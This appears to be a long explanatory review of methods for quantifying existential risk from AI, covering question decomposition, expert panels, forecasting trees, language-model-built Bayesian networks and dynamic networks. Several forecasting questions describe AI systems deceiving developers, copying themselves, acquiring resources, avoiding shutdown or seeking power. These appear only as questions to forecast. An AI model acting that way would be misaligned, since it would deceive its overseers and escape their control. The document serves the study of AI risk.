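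The researchers repeated the questionnaire to see how consistent the answers were. They measured accuracy with a quadratic score, which penalises the squared distance between a probability and the truth. Answers that used a related event were both more consistent and more accurate. Kleinmuntz and colleagues explain that combining several estimates cancels some random error and makes people's probabilities less extreme.

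Averaging does reduce errors in this way. If B has a 50% probability and the two conditional estimates have independent errors of 10 percentage points, their average has an error of only about 7 points. Carlsmith's argument multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them, so errors in the same direction build up. A full Bayesian network averages over the rows of each table, including those where an earlier premise is false, and also multiplies along each path. The 1996 result therefore supports filling in the whole table more than it supports multiplying a chain of premises.

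The closest experiment to Carlsmith's method is in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (1988). Wright, Saunders and Ayton asked 36 people to forecast real events, and calculated the probabilities of compound events, such as two things both happening, from each person's marginal and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the same people's direct forecasts, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The participants had no training in forecasting, and their compound events were presumably much simpler than an AI catastrophe.

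The way a modeller splits a question can also bias the result. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, show that people's probabilities are biased towards equal shares for every listed possibility. Suppose someone believes that catastrophe has a 10% chance, but their answers move a quarter of the way towards equal shares. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they will give catastrophe 20%. If the modeller instead lists four kinds of catastrophe and "no catastrophe", their answers for the four kinds will add up to 27.5%. A long chain of premises can lower the estimate, through Soares's multi-stage fallacy.

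*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is similarly cautious about multiplying yes-or-no probabilities. It quotes a 2006 review in which Lawrence and colleagues warn that splitting a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or the extra questions tire people out. Both problems are likely when experts have to fill in a table with 32 probabilities about worlds nobody has seen.

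### Roger and Kryś on direct questions

The same disagreement came up in 2026 in the comments on SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the team's detailed questions about steps of a cyberattack gave better estimates than describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them for the median annual risk. He expected the direct question to give better estimates, especially when experts know more about the system than just its test scores.

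Roger's main concern was what SaferAI's models leave out, which he considers more important than the accuracy of the individual inputs. If attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them. If losses grow, companies may spend more on defence and governments may step in. The models omit these effects, but someone who answers a direct question can take them into account. Roger also thinks nuclear safety is a poor precedent, because risk estimates there rely much more on modelling.

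Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. He worried that experts given a broad question would imagine different scenarios without realising it. He cited earlier research in favour of detailed questions, including the 1996 experiments, but acknowledged that it was old and might not apply to SaferAI's models. He was also unsure whether the gains would remain after the model combined all the answers.

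Roger thought easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every input but not on the total risk, they must disagree with the model, and its result doesn't show that disagreement. Suppose two experts accept all four inputs in the earlier invented example, which gave $20 million of damage a year. One expects the profits to triple the number of attackers, and the other expects better defences to halve the success rate. Their own forecasts are $60 million and $10 million, but the model gives $20 million for both.

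If Kryś had asked only for the total in this example, he would have got $60 million and $10 million without learning that one expert was thinking about attackers and the other about defenders. Kryś said that a main purpose of the models is to show which factors the risk comes from, so that people can decide which safeguards to improve. He accepted that an organiser could ask experts directly what drives the risk, but thought an explicit network makes disagreements clearer. Roger also supported explicit modelling as a way for experts to explain their predictions. However, he objected to calculating the final figure by a rigid procedure instead of using the narrow answers as evidence for an overall judgement.

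Asking the same experts both kinds of question would therefore be more informative than choosing one. If someone's direct estimate is far from the figure calculated from their detailed answers, either they have made a mistake somewhere or the graph lacks something they consider important, and they can then say which. SaferAI could do this with its existing models without waiting for any attacks.

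Testing which method is more accurate would require a large set of questions that resolve within about a year. Each question would involve several steps, such as whether an AI system will reach a given score, whether criminals will then use it in a certain kind of attack, and whether reported losses will pass a threshold. The organiser would randomly assign experts to three groups and give them all the same information and time. One group would estimate the final outcome directly. Another would fill in the tables of a fixed network, which would calculate the forecast. The third would also fill in the tables but could change the calculated forecast after seeing it.

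The quadratic score would then show which group was most accurate. If the calculated forecasts were more accurate than the direct ones, that would support Kryś. If the direct forecasts were more accurate, or if experts in the third group improved the network's results by changing them, that would support Roger's claim that the model leaves out important considerations. The organiser should also check whether the calculated probabilities tend to be too low, as critics of long chains of premises predict.

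The forum post suggests a smaller version in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts in less than six hours, some directly and some by multiplication. That is probably too few to compare the two methods. On the quadratic score, a perfect forecast gets 0 and an answer of 50% always gets 0.25. Suppose the difference between the methods' scores varies by about 0.15 from question to question. Even if forecasters used both methods on all 70 questions, the average difference would be uncertain by about 0.035 in either direction, which could easily hide a useful improvement. Measuring the average difference to within 0.01 would take more than 800 questions.

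## Question trees built with forecasters

A forecast about human extinction by 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, looked for earlier events that ought to change such a forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe how they built simplified Bayesian networks from interviews. Each tree ends in an "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The other nodes are yes-or-no questions with earlier deadlines, such as 2030 or 2050. As in the MTAIR model, the arrows between nodes need not represent causes.

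### From an interview to a question

The team interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then for events by about 2030 that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee listed several events, chose the best one, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They then repeated this for later dates. The result was usually a single path of worsening signs, like Carlsmith's premises.

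FRI staff turned the chosen events into questions with checkable answers. One expert feared a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important area of public life and the response is inadequate. The final question resolves yes if AI systems do any of five things by 2030, such as freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for a year or keeping 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. This version comes much closer to the clarity principle than the expert's idea, but it drops the condition that the response be inadequate. Automated fraud checks at banks might even count. McCaslin and colleagues mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over possible financial crime in 2019–20, a number equal to about 1% of the population, though presumably not all for a year.

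The interviews led to 75 questions, too many to study closely. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and FRI colleagues ranked the questions as they thought worried experts would. The team used both sets of judgements to choose a shortlist, and added two randomly chosen low-ranked questions as a check. The superforecasters later spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions from the interviews.

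### Measuring how informative a question is

A question is informative if both answers are reasonably likely and learning the answer would change the forecast. FRI combines these two criteria in a measure called value of information.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report on a related FRI study, give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, their forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their forecast rises to 29.7%. These average out to the current forecast:

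0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

This holds for anyone whose beliefs are consistent, because someone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. The expected change is therefore always zero, so a useful measure has to count the size of a change regardless of its direction. The simplest such measure is the average size of the change, which here is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or 7.5 percentage points.

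FRI uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D is 0.123 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.0057 for the rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of each change, gives a value of information of 0.029. The maximum possible value comes from learning whether the catastrophe will happen, which has a 25% chance of moving the forecast to 100% and a 75% chance of moving it to zero. The same formula gives 0.562 for this maximum, so the event provides 0.029 / 0.562, or about 5%, of it.

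Scores on this scale look low even for important questions. Learning the speed of takeoff in the toy network scores only 5.5%.

### The comparison with forecasting websites

To see whether the interviews had been worth the effort, the team compared the questions from them with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, such as whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess by 2028. Among questions with deadlines around 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant.

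Only seven or eight people supplied these scores, and one of them had a large effect on the results. The top question for 2030, about AI locking people out of public life, averaged 3.55% of the maximum. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which scores 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the overall advantage would fall from nine times to roughly six.

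The scores were also unstable. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same person's answers to the same question had scored 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's scores in the two rounds was 0.03, so first-round scores were almost useless for predicting second-round scores. A question about revenue from deep learning scored zero with every respondent in the first round and ranked second in the next. The longer forecasts are probably more trustworthy, but the ranking of individual questions deserves little trust.

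The comparison also gave the interview questions an advantage, because most of them had already been filtered for being informative, partly using the same superforecasters' judgements, while the website questions had been chosen only for popularity. The result is decent evidence that looking for informative questions produces better ones than choosing popular ones, but it can't show how much the interviews contributed.

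Eleven experts each answered fewer of the questions. They put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% among the superforecasters. Their most informative question, at 15% of the maximum, was whether the world would still lack aligned AGI by 2070. A yes raised the experts' estimate of the risk by half on average but slightly lowered the superforecasters' estimate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. A network with separate nodes for whether AGI exists and whether it is aligned would show this difference.

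### Combining several answers

Seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, because separate forecasts for each question don't establish what to believe once several have been answered. The four questions were the one about AI locking people out, whether extinction-level pathogens become feasible, whether AI kills over a million people without an effective response, and whether developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI. The superforecasters gave the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. These extinction probabilities fill in a complete table for a node with four parents.

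If all four answers were yes, their average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if all were no, it would be 0.3 times as high. Multiplying the average multipliers for a yes to each question (13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4) would instead give over 1,400, which would raise the starting probability of 0.25% to well above 100%. The product is too high partly because a few extreme answers inflate the averages, and partly because the questions overlap, since a power-seeking AI could be the one that kills a million people.

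### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to show that they understand each other's arguments and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

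Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that could happen by 2030. Everyone spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these, and participants spent about an hour on each of four questions.

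They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, this one excludes a future in which many people survive but permanently lose power to AI.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
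|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Some of the modest convergence had causes other than the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public reacted to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

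Different expectations for the years to 2030 also explain little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would reassure the concerned group. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

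There is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers here. As long as the more worried of two people remains the more worried, a crux can be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose a concerned person puts catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. The concerned person thinks a certain test result is 60% likely, and would move to 26% if it occurs and 11% if it doesn't. The sceptic thinks it is 20% likely, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap would therefore be 23 points if the result occurs and 10.5 if it doesn't. With a compromise probability of 40% for the result, the expected gap is 15.5 points. If the two had agreed on the probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 19, because each person's possible forecasts average out to their current one. An earlier FRI tournament had found that experts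 and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI.

The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed much more about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their median probabilities for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

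### What weak links mean for updating a network

These results limit what anyone can expect from updating a network as new evidence arrives. If researchers had a test that correctly indicated the speed of takeoff in the toy network 80% of the time, a result pointing to a fast takeoff would raise the chance of catastrophe from 18.7% to 25.4%, and the opposite result would lower it to 14.6%. The test would score 1.8% of the maximum, a third of the score for takeoff speed itself. A real test in 2030 would probably be several uncertain steps further from the outcome, and so even less informative.

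The starting probabilities therefore matter for a long time. To move from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, someone would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, or roughly eight independent findings that are each twice as likely. Unless something dramatic happened, two people could update a network correctly on every test and incident until 2030 and still disagree almost as much as they do now.

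The relative changes can still be large. The superforecasters' estimate after four yeses would be about 36 times their estimate after four noes, which might matter to a government watching for warning signs. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, an earlier research proposal, argued that better forecasts would be very valuable even if they helped only with planning one to five years ahead.

A network can also include nodes that matter to only one side. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people take the structure of someone else's model and fill in their own probabilities. A sceptic's probabilities would then show whether they ignore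 alignment research because they expect it to succeed or because they think its failure would do little harm.

### Whether people update as they say they will

All these scores depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking those predictions by surveying the forecasters again once the 2030 questions have answers. A question can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the deadline, so an early check would cover mainly yes answers, which are the ones that were expected to cause alarm.

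The repeated surveys give some reason for doubt. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think recent events or the exercise of working through the 16 combinations may have caused this. These roughly fourfold increases were larger than most of the changes superforecasters had predicted if a single question resolved yes. If merely thinking about the scenarios caused the increases, no node in the tree could have accounted for them.

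The wording of the questions will also make the later comparison harder. The short summary of one 2030 question describes a costly incident after which developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively. Under the full wording, the question resolves yes if a leading company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even if no harm followed. On average, the superforecasters said a yes would roughly triple their probability of extinction. Someone who had imagined the costly incident could reasonably change their forecast much less after reading a company's report on its own tests.

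## Networks built or filled in by language models

The MTAIR map, SaferAI's expert panel and FRI's interviews each took people weeks or months. Language models can do similar work in minutes. Researchers have used them to turn a published argument into a network and to supply the probabilities for a network that people have drawn.

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer 2025), a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, presents AMTAIR, a program that builds the whole network. The name adds "automating" to that of the manual MTAIR project. Meyer hoped to extract networks from many authors and test the same policies in each, to find ones that reduce the risk whichever author is right.

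### From Carlsmith's text to a graph

The program's main test was Carlsmith's report, which it turned into a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows. The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* prints parts of the result, including the part covering Carlsmith's last two premises, disempowerment (40%) and existential catastrophe (95%).

In the first stage, a language model (GPT-4 or Claude) reads the text, picks out the claims and works out which ones influence which. It writes them as an outline in ArgDown, a text format for argument maps. The final effect is at the top, and each cause is indented below its effect:

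```
[Existential_Catastrophe]
 + [Human_Disempowerment]
   + [Scale_Of_Power_Seeking]
```

The indentation represents the arrows, so disempowerment is a parent of catastrophe. A claim can appear in several places, so the outline can represent a common cause. The prompt instructs the language model to make the author's own causal picture explicit without improving it.

In the second stage, ordinary code reads the outline and writes a question for every probability the network might need, over 100 for Carlsmith's argument. A language model answers the questions, and the answers are added to the outline in a format Meyer calls BayesDown. For this passage, the answers give catastrophe a probability of 95% if disempowerment happens and 0% if it doesn't. More code then converts the outline into a table whose rows each list one node's parents, states and probabilities. It uses this table to build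 the conditional probability tables and draw an interactive graph.

The numbers printed for this passage are inconsistent. The program also prompts the language model for each node's overall probability, and the model returned 20.8% for disempowerment and 5% for catastrophe. But at a 95% chance of catastrophe given disempowerment, 20.8% implies about 20% for catastrophe, four times the stated 5%. The 20.8% is exactly the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4), so the model seems to have assigned an intermediate result to the wrong node. Including the fourth and fifth premises gives 5.4% for disempowerment, and so about 5% for catastrophe.

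A Bayesian network can calculate the overall probability of a node with parents from its probability tables, so nobody needs to supply it. Asking for it separately would be a useful check if the program compared the supplied figure with the calculated one. In the code Meyer prints, however, the label on each node shows the supplied figure.

### Checking the structure and the probabilities

To test the method, Johannes and Jelena Meyer, who had experience in formal logic, independently extracted networks by hand from Carlsmith's report and a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. The thesis gives details only for the paper, which is about how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk.

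The two readers agreed almost perfectly on the main nodes and their connections. Both found the same four mechanisms, including arms races between states and the concentration of corporate power. Their probabilities differed much more, by as much as 30 percentage points for the chance of nuclear conflict if AI compromises political decision-making. Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could take the paper's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean anything from 40% to 70%.

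This was a comparison between two people. Meyer reports that the program itself found the main chain of Carlsmith's argument and that its probabilities fell within the range of human readings, but gives no scores. Human readings can differ by 30 points, so falling within their range is an easy test. Meyer also mentions a structural accuracy of 70–80%, but only as a level at which the program might become useful. He calls the validation preliminary and acknowledges in the appendix *From Prototype to Platform* that the prototype is prone to puzzling failures.

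Meyer identifies four features of prose that cause trouble: unstated assumptions, conditions nested inside other conditions, vague words such as "significant", and phrases such as "this approach" that could refer to several things. The human readers had similar problems when they had to decide whether several passages about social media recommendations described one causal link or more than one.

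The printed results also contain arithmetic errors. Meyer's simplest test was a three-sentence text about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The program drew the arrows correctly, but the table gives the sprinkler a 44.8% chance of being on and the grass a 32.2% chance of being wet. The conditional probabilities imply 32.2% for the sprinkler and 45.3% for the grass, so the two figures seem to have been swapped. Human transcription can also introduce errors. Meyer's chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument that multiply to 6.4%, but gives the total as 5%.

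### Stated and supplied probabilities

Anyone can catch that last mistake by looking up Carlsmith's numbers, but most of the numbers in the extracted network have no original to compare them with. Carlsmith gives six probabilities, and a network with 23 nodes and 29 arrows needs at least 52, even if every node has only two states. Each node's probability table has at least one row, and each arrow into the node adds at least one more.

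| Entry in the network | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, given disempowerment | 95% | Carlsmith's sixth premise |
| Disempowerment overall | 20.8% | Product of Carlsmith's first three premises, on the wrong node |
| Deployment, given strong incentives and deception by the AI | 90% | Apparently the language model |
| Deployment, given weak incentives and no deception | 30% | Apparently the language model |
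| Deployment overall | 70% | Apparently the language model |

Meyer acknowledges that the language model inferred values where Carlsmith gave none. The second-stage prompt, as printed, contains the questions, the outline and an instruction to "estimate" the probabilities, but not Carlsmith's report. Unless the report was in the same conversation, the model could reproduce his numbers only by recalling them from training.

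Readers can easily mistake such a number for the author's once it is in the network. Later in the same chapter, Meyer attributes to Carlsmith's original model a 70% chance that people deploy a misaligned system, and uses this figure to evaluate a policy. Meyer calculates that if mandatory safety certification cut the 70% to between 10% and 20%, the risk of existential catastrophe would fall from about 5% to about 1.2%. Meyer presents this as an advance from vaguely claiming that regulation would help to measuring a reduction of "75%±15%". But the 70% is not one of Carlsmith's premises, and the size of the reduction mostly follows from Meyer's assumption that certification would be 80–90% effective. The exercise makes Carlsmith's argument appear to support a precise estimate without adding any information about certification.

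Translating an author's words into numbers is a milder form of the same problem. In the sprinkler text, people "usually" don't run the sprinkler when it rains, and the program turned this into a 1% chance that they do. Another reader might have chosen 20%, but "usually" at least implies that the chance is below 50%.

If the text gives no indication of a probability, AMTAIR is designed to use "maximum entropy", which means 50% for a yes-or-no question. Meyer considers this conservative, but it can change the result a lot. In the toy network, the chance of catastrophe when alignment and governance both succeed is 1%. If an author had omitted that probability and the program had filled in 50%, the overall chance of catastrophe would have risen from 18.7% to 34%.

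Supplied numbers can still be useful as placeholders if readers can tell which ones they are, as they can in Pilditch's colour-coded tables. An extraction program could attach the author's sentence to each probability stated as a number, give a range for each one expressed in words, and mark the remaining numbers as the language model's own. Users could then vary the marked numbers to see how much the result depends on them.

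### Simulated experts

SaferAI openly used language models' estimates in place of those from experts it lacked the resources to consult on eight of its nine cyberattack scenarios. Murray and colleagues wrote five personas of security experts with different backgrounds and gave them to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt included the value of a factor without AI and a hacking task that the attackers' AI could solve. The simulated expert had to break the task into steps, judge how hard they were, make a first estimate, consider what the range of that estimate implied and then give a final answer. The team used a single round because a second one had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. One human expert checked all the answers for implausible values.

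For ransomware attacks on small firms, the team could compare the simulated experts with its nine human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these quantities, the two groups' estimates of AI's effect on total damage sometimes differed much more.

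The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less. Those estimates make little sense, since the question assumed that an AI able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have reacted to how relevant each task seemed, or that its judgment of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking.

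Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated this comparison with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz had also contributed to SaferAI's report. Each panel had five personas and answered in two rounds, and another language model summarised the arguments between rounds. Again, the panels' estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities and further away for the numbers of attackers and attempts.

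The panels also gave much lower figures for ransom payments, and their written reasoning showed why. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that these victims pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000, when the question was about the amount paid by those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An advantage of finding an ambiguity this way is that the question can be asked again without reconvening a human panel. But the new agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement on the first attempt would have been, because the disagreement with the humans prompted the rewording.

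The experiment also measured how much variety the personas add. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the summary and second round, the average difference fell to 0.5 points between personas but only to 4.4 between language models. Five personas on one language model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than a panel of five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models, because the final spread within a panel is too small.

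Lorenz and Fritz also tested the panels on questions with known answers, asking them to predict an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark from the scores of other systems. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by only about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. The predictions became much worse when the names of the systems and the benchmark were hidden, which suggests that the panels normally use relevant knowledge. Even with full information, the true score fell within the simulated experts' plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. These questions are also far easier than any in Carlsmith's argument, because the panels could use the scores of similar systems for comparison.

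### Asking 241 language models about existential risk

A language model can also give an overall probability without a network. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question has no deadline, so the answers are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 or with forecasts for 2100.

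Kauk asked each language model five times at every level of reasoning it offered, without web access, and averaged the answers. The table compares the results at default settings with the human researchers' answers.

| Group | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the language models and 23 for the researchers. This comparison somewhat overstates the language models' consistency, because their figure uses averages of five answers, while each researcher answered once. Judging by the variation between repeated runs, single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still far below the researchers'.

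The estimates rose with price, which Kauk uses as a rough measure of capability. A typical language model's estimate was 7% at the cheap end and 13.2% at the expensive end. Newer language models did not give higher estimates on average, but their estimates were closer together. More reasoning barely changed the estimate, though it raised the upper end of the range the language models gave. When asked to choose the most likely cause from four options, they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers.

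The language models have learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the 2023 survey and other published estimates, and developers use similar methods to shape their answers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

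A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With 241 language models and a correlation of 0.1, that is fewer than 10 independent estimates, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is about 2. Nobody knows the real correlation, and the narrow spread can't reveal it. If every language model had learned the same mistaken figure, they would agree just as closely.

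The agreement does show that current language models consistently give the 10% answer to this question, so it would be noticeable if a new model departed from it or the whole group shifted. It also means that asking more language models is a poor way to represent disagreement in a Bayesian network. A modeller who used the spread of their answers as second-order uncertainty would leave out most of the views held by the surveyed researchers. Averaging the language models' answers with the researchers' could also count the same opinions twice, because the models were trained on what those researchers had published.

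Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from training, and whether they follow measured capabilities. Withholding Carlsmith's report from training would also help test extracted networks. If a language model then produced probabilities similar to his from the outline alone, it could not be repeating his numbers from memory, although it might have learned similar ones from other authors.

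## Feedback and changing policy in a graph without loops

No path of arrows in a Bayesian network may lead back to its starting point, but several important influences on AI risk form loops. A serious incident may lead to regulation, which makes later incidents less likely. AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems. A published forecast of disaster may frighten people into preventing it. RAND, a US research organisation, models another loop in which countries or blocs with better AI deploy more of it, reinvest the gains and extend their lead.

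### Why a loop breaks the calculation

Multiplying a network's tables gives valid probabilities because parents always come first in the order, and a loop has no such order. Suppose an analyst draws an arrow from incidents to regulation and another one back. They enter an 80% chance of regulation if there is an incident and 10% if there isn't, then a 10% chance of an incident with regulation and 30% without. Multiplying the entries gives this table:

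| | Regulation | No regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| No incident | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |

The four results add up to 0.86 instead of 1. Scaling them up doesn't help, because the chance of an incident given regulation would then be 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%, when the analyst had entered 10%. No set of probabilities fits all four inputs, because the first two imply that incidents and regulation tend to occur together and the last two imply the opposite. Both can be true because they are about different times. An incident this year makes regulation more likely next year, and regulation makes incidents less likely the year after.

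Two facts that are only evidence about each other do not form a loop, because a single arrow carries information in both directions. For example, the number of breakthroughs still needed for HLMI affects when it will arrive, and an early arrival suggests few are needed. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, one of the MTAIR project's posts, the arrow runs from the arrival date to the number of breakthroughs. The team admits that this can feel backwards, but MTAIR's arrows do not have to represent causes.

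### Cutting or folding the loop

The simplest remedy is to leave out one of the arrows, as the toy network does. In it, governance affects the chance of catastrophe, but accidents never affect governance. This is reasonable for a forecast about next year, since laws usually take longer than that to pass, but much less reasonable for a forecast about 2070.

The MTAIR project mostly handled loops in another way, by representing the whole loop as a single part of the graph. For example, one part represents whether there will be an intelligence explosion. This already covers the feedback loop, so the graph needs only the conditions under which an explosion would happen. The feedback can work through software, if more intelligent systems design still more intelligent ones. It can also work through hardware, if AI systems improve chip production and the extra chips run more AI systems, which do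 more hardware research. In that case, total capability could grow explosively even if no individual system became more intelligent.

Folding the loop removes most of the information about timing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that modellers have neglected the "generation time", the time one trip around the loop takes. Suppose each trip doubles capability. If the trips take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and capability approaches infinity as the two years end. If no trip can take less than a month, capability eventually doubles every month but never becomes infinite. An expert might answer yes to the MTAIR question in both cases, even though a government would have more time to react in the second.

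The model treats people's reactions as steps in one direction, so takeoff speed affects whether people can correct a misbehaving system in time, but successful correction cannot slow the takeoff. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* adds that laws, institutions and other AI systems may stop the leading project from gaining a decisive advantage. It also acknowledges leaving out the possibility that humanity recovers from a temporary loss of control.

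Other modellers represent a reaction as a single sudden change. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses a January 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which investment in AI grows at its current rate until a "wakeup time" and then rises sharply. Davidson guessed that this would happen around 2034, a date the post describes as already looking far too late. The post also describes the single change as a modelling convenience, since people notice and react gradually.

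### A copy of the graph for each period

A dynamic Bayesian network represents feedback by repeating the graph for each period, with arrows from one copy to the next. For example, regulation in period 1 affects incidents in period 1, which affect regulation in period 2. The arrows between periods only point forward in time, so the feedback doesn't create a loop.

An invented example with three periods shows how this works. The risk of catastrophe is 10% per period under loose rules and 2% under tight rules. The rules start loose. After each loose period that humanity survives, there is a 30% chance of a warning event, such as an accident that alarms the public. The rules then tighten with probability 80% if there was a warning and 10% if there wasn't, and once tight they stay tight. The chance that they tighten after any one loose period is therefore

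0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Humanity has a 90% chance of reaching period 2. The probability that it gets there with tight rules is 0.9 × 0.31 = 27.9%, and the probability that it gets there with loose rules is 62.1%. The risk in period 2 is 0.621 × 0.1 + 0.279 × 0.02, or 6.8%. The risk in period 3 is calculated the same way.

| Period | Humanity survives to this period and rules are loose | Humanity survives to this period and rules are tight | Catastrophe during the period |
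|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 62.1% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 44.7% | 4.7% |

The total risk is 21.5%. If the rules never changed, it would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, so the possibility of tightening them removes about a fifth of the risk. Almost half of the 21.5% comes from the first period, before anyone has responded. Even a government that always tightened the rules after a warning, but never without one, would face a total risk of 21.7%, because warnings are uncommon and the first one may come too late.

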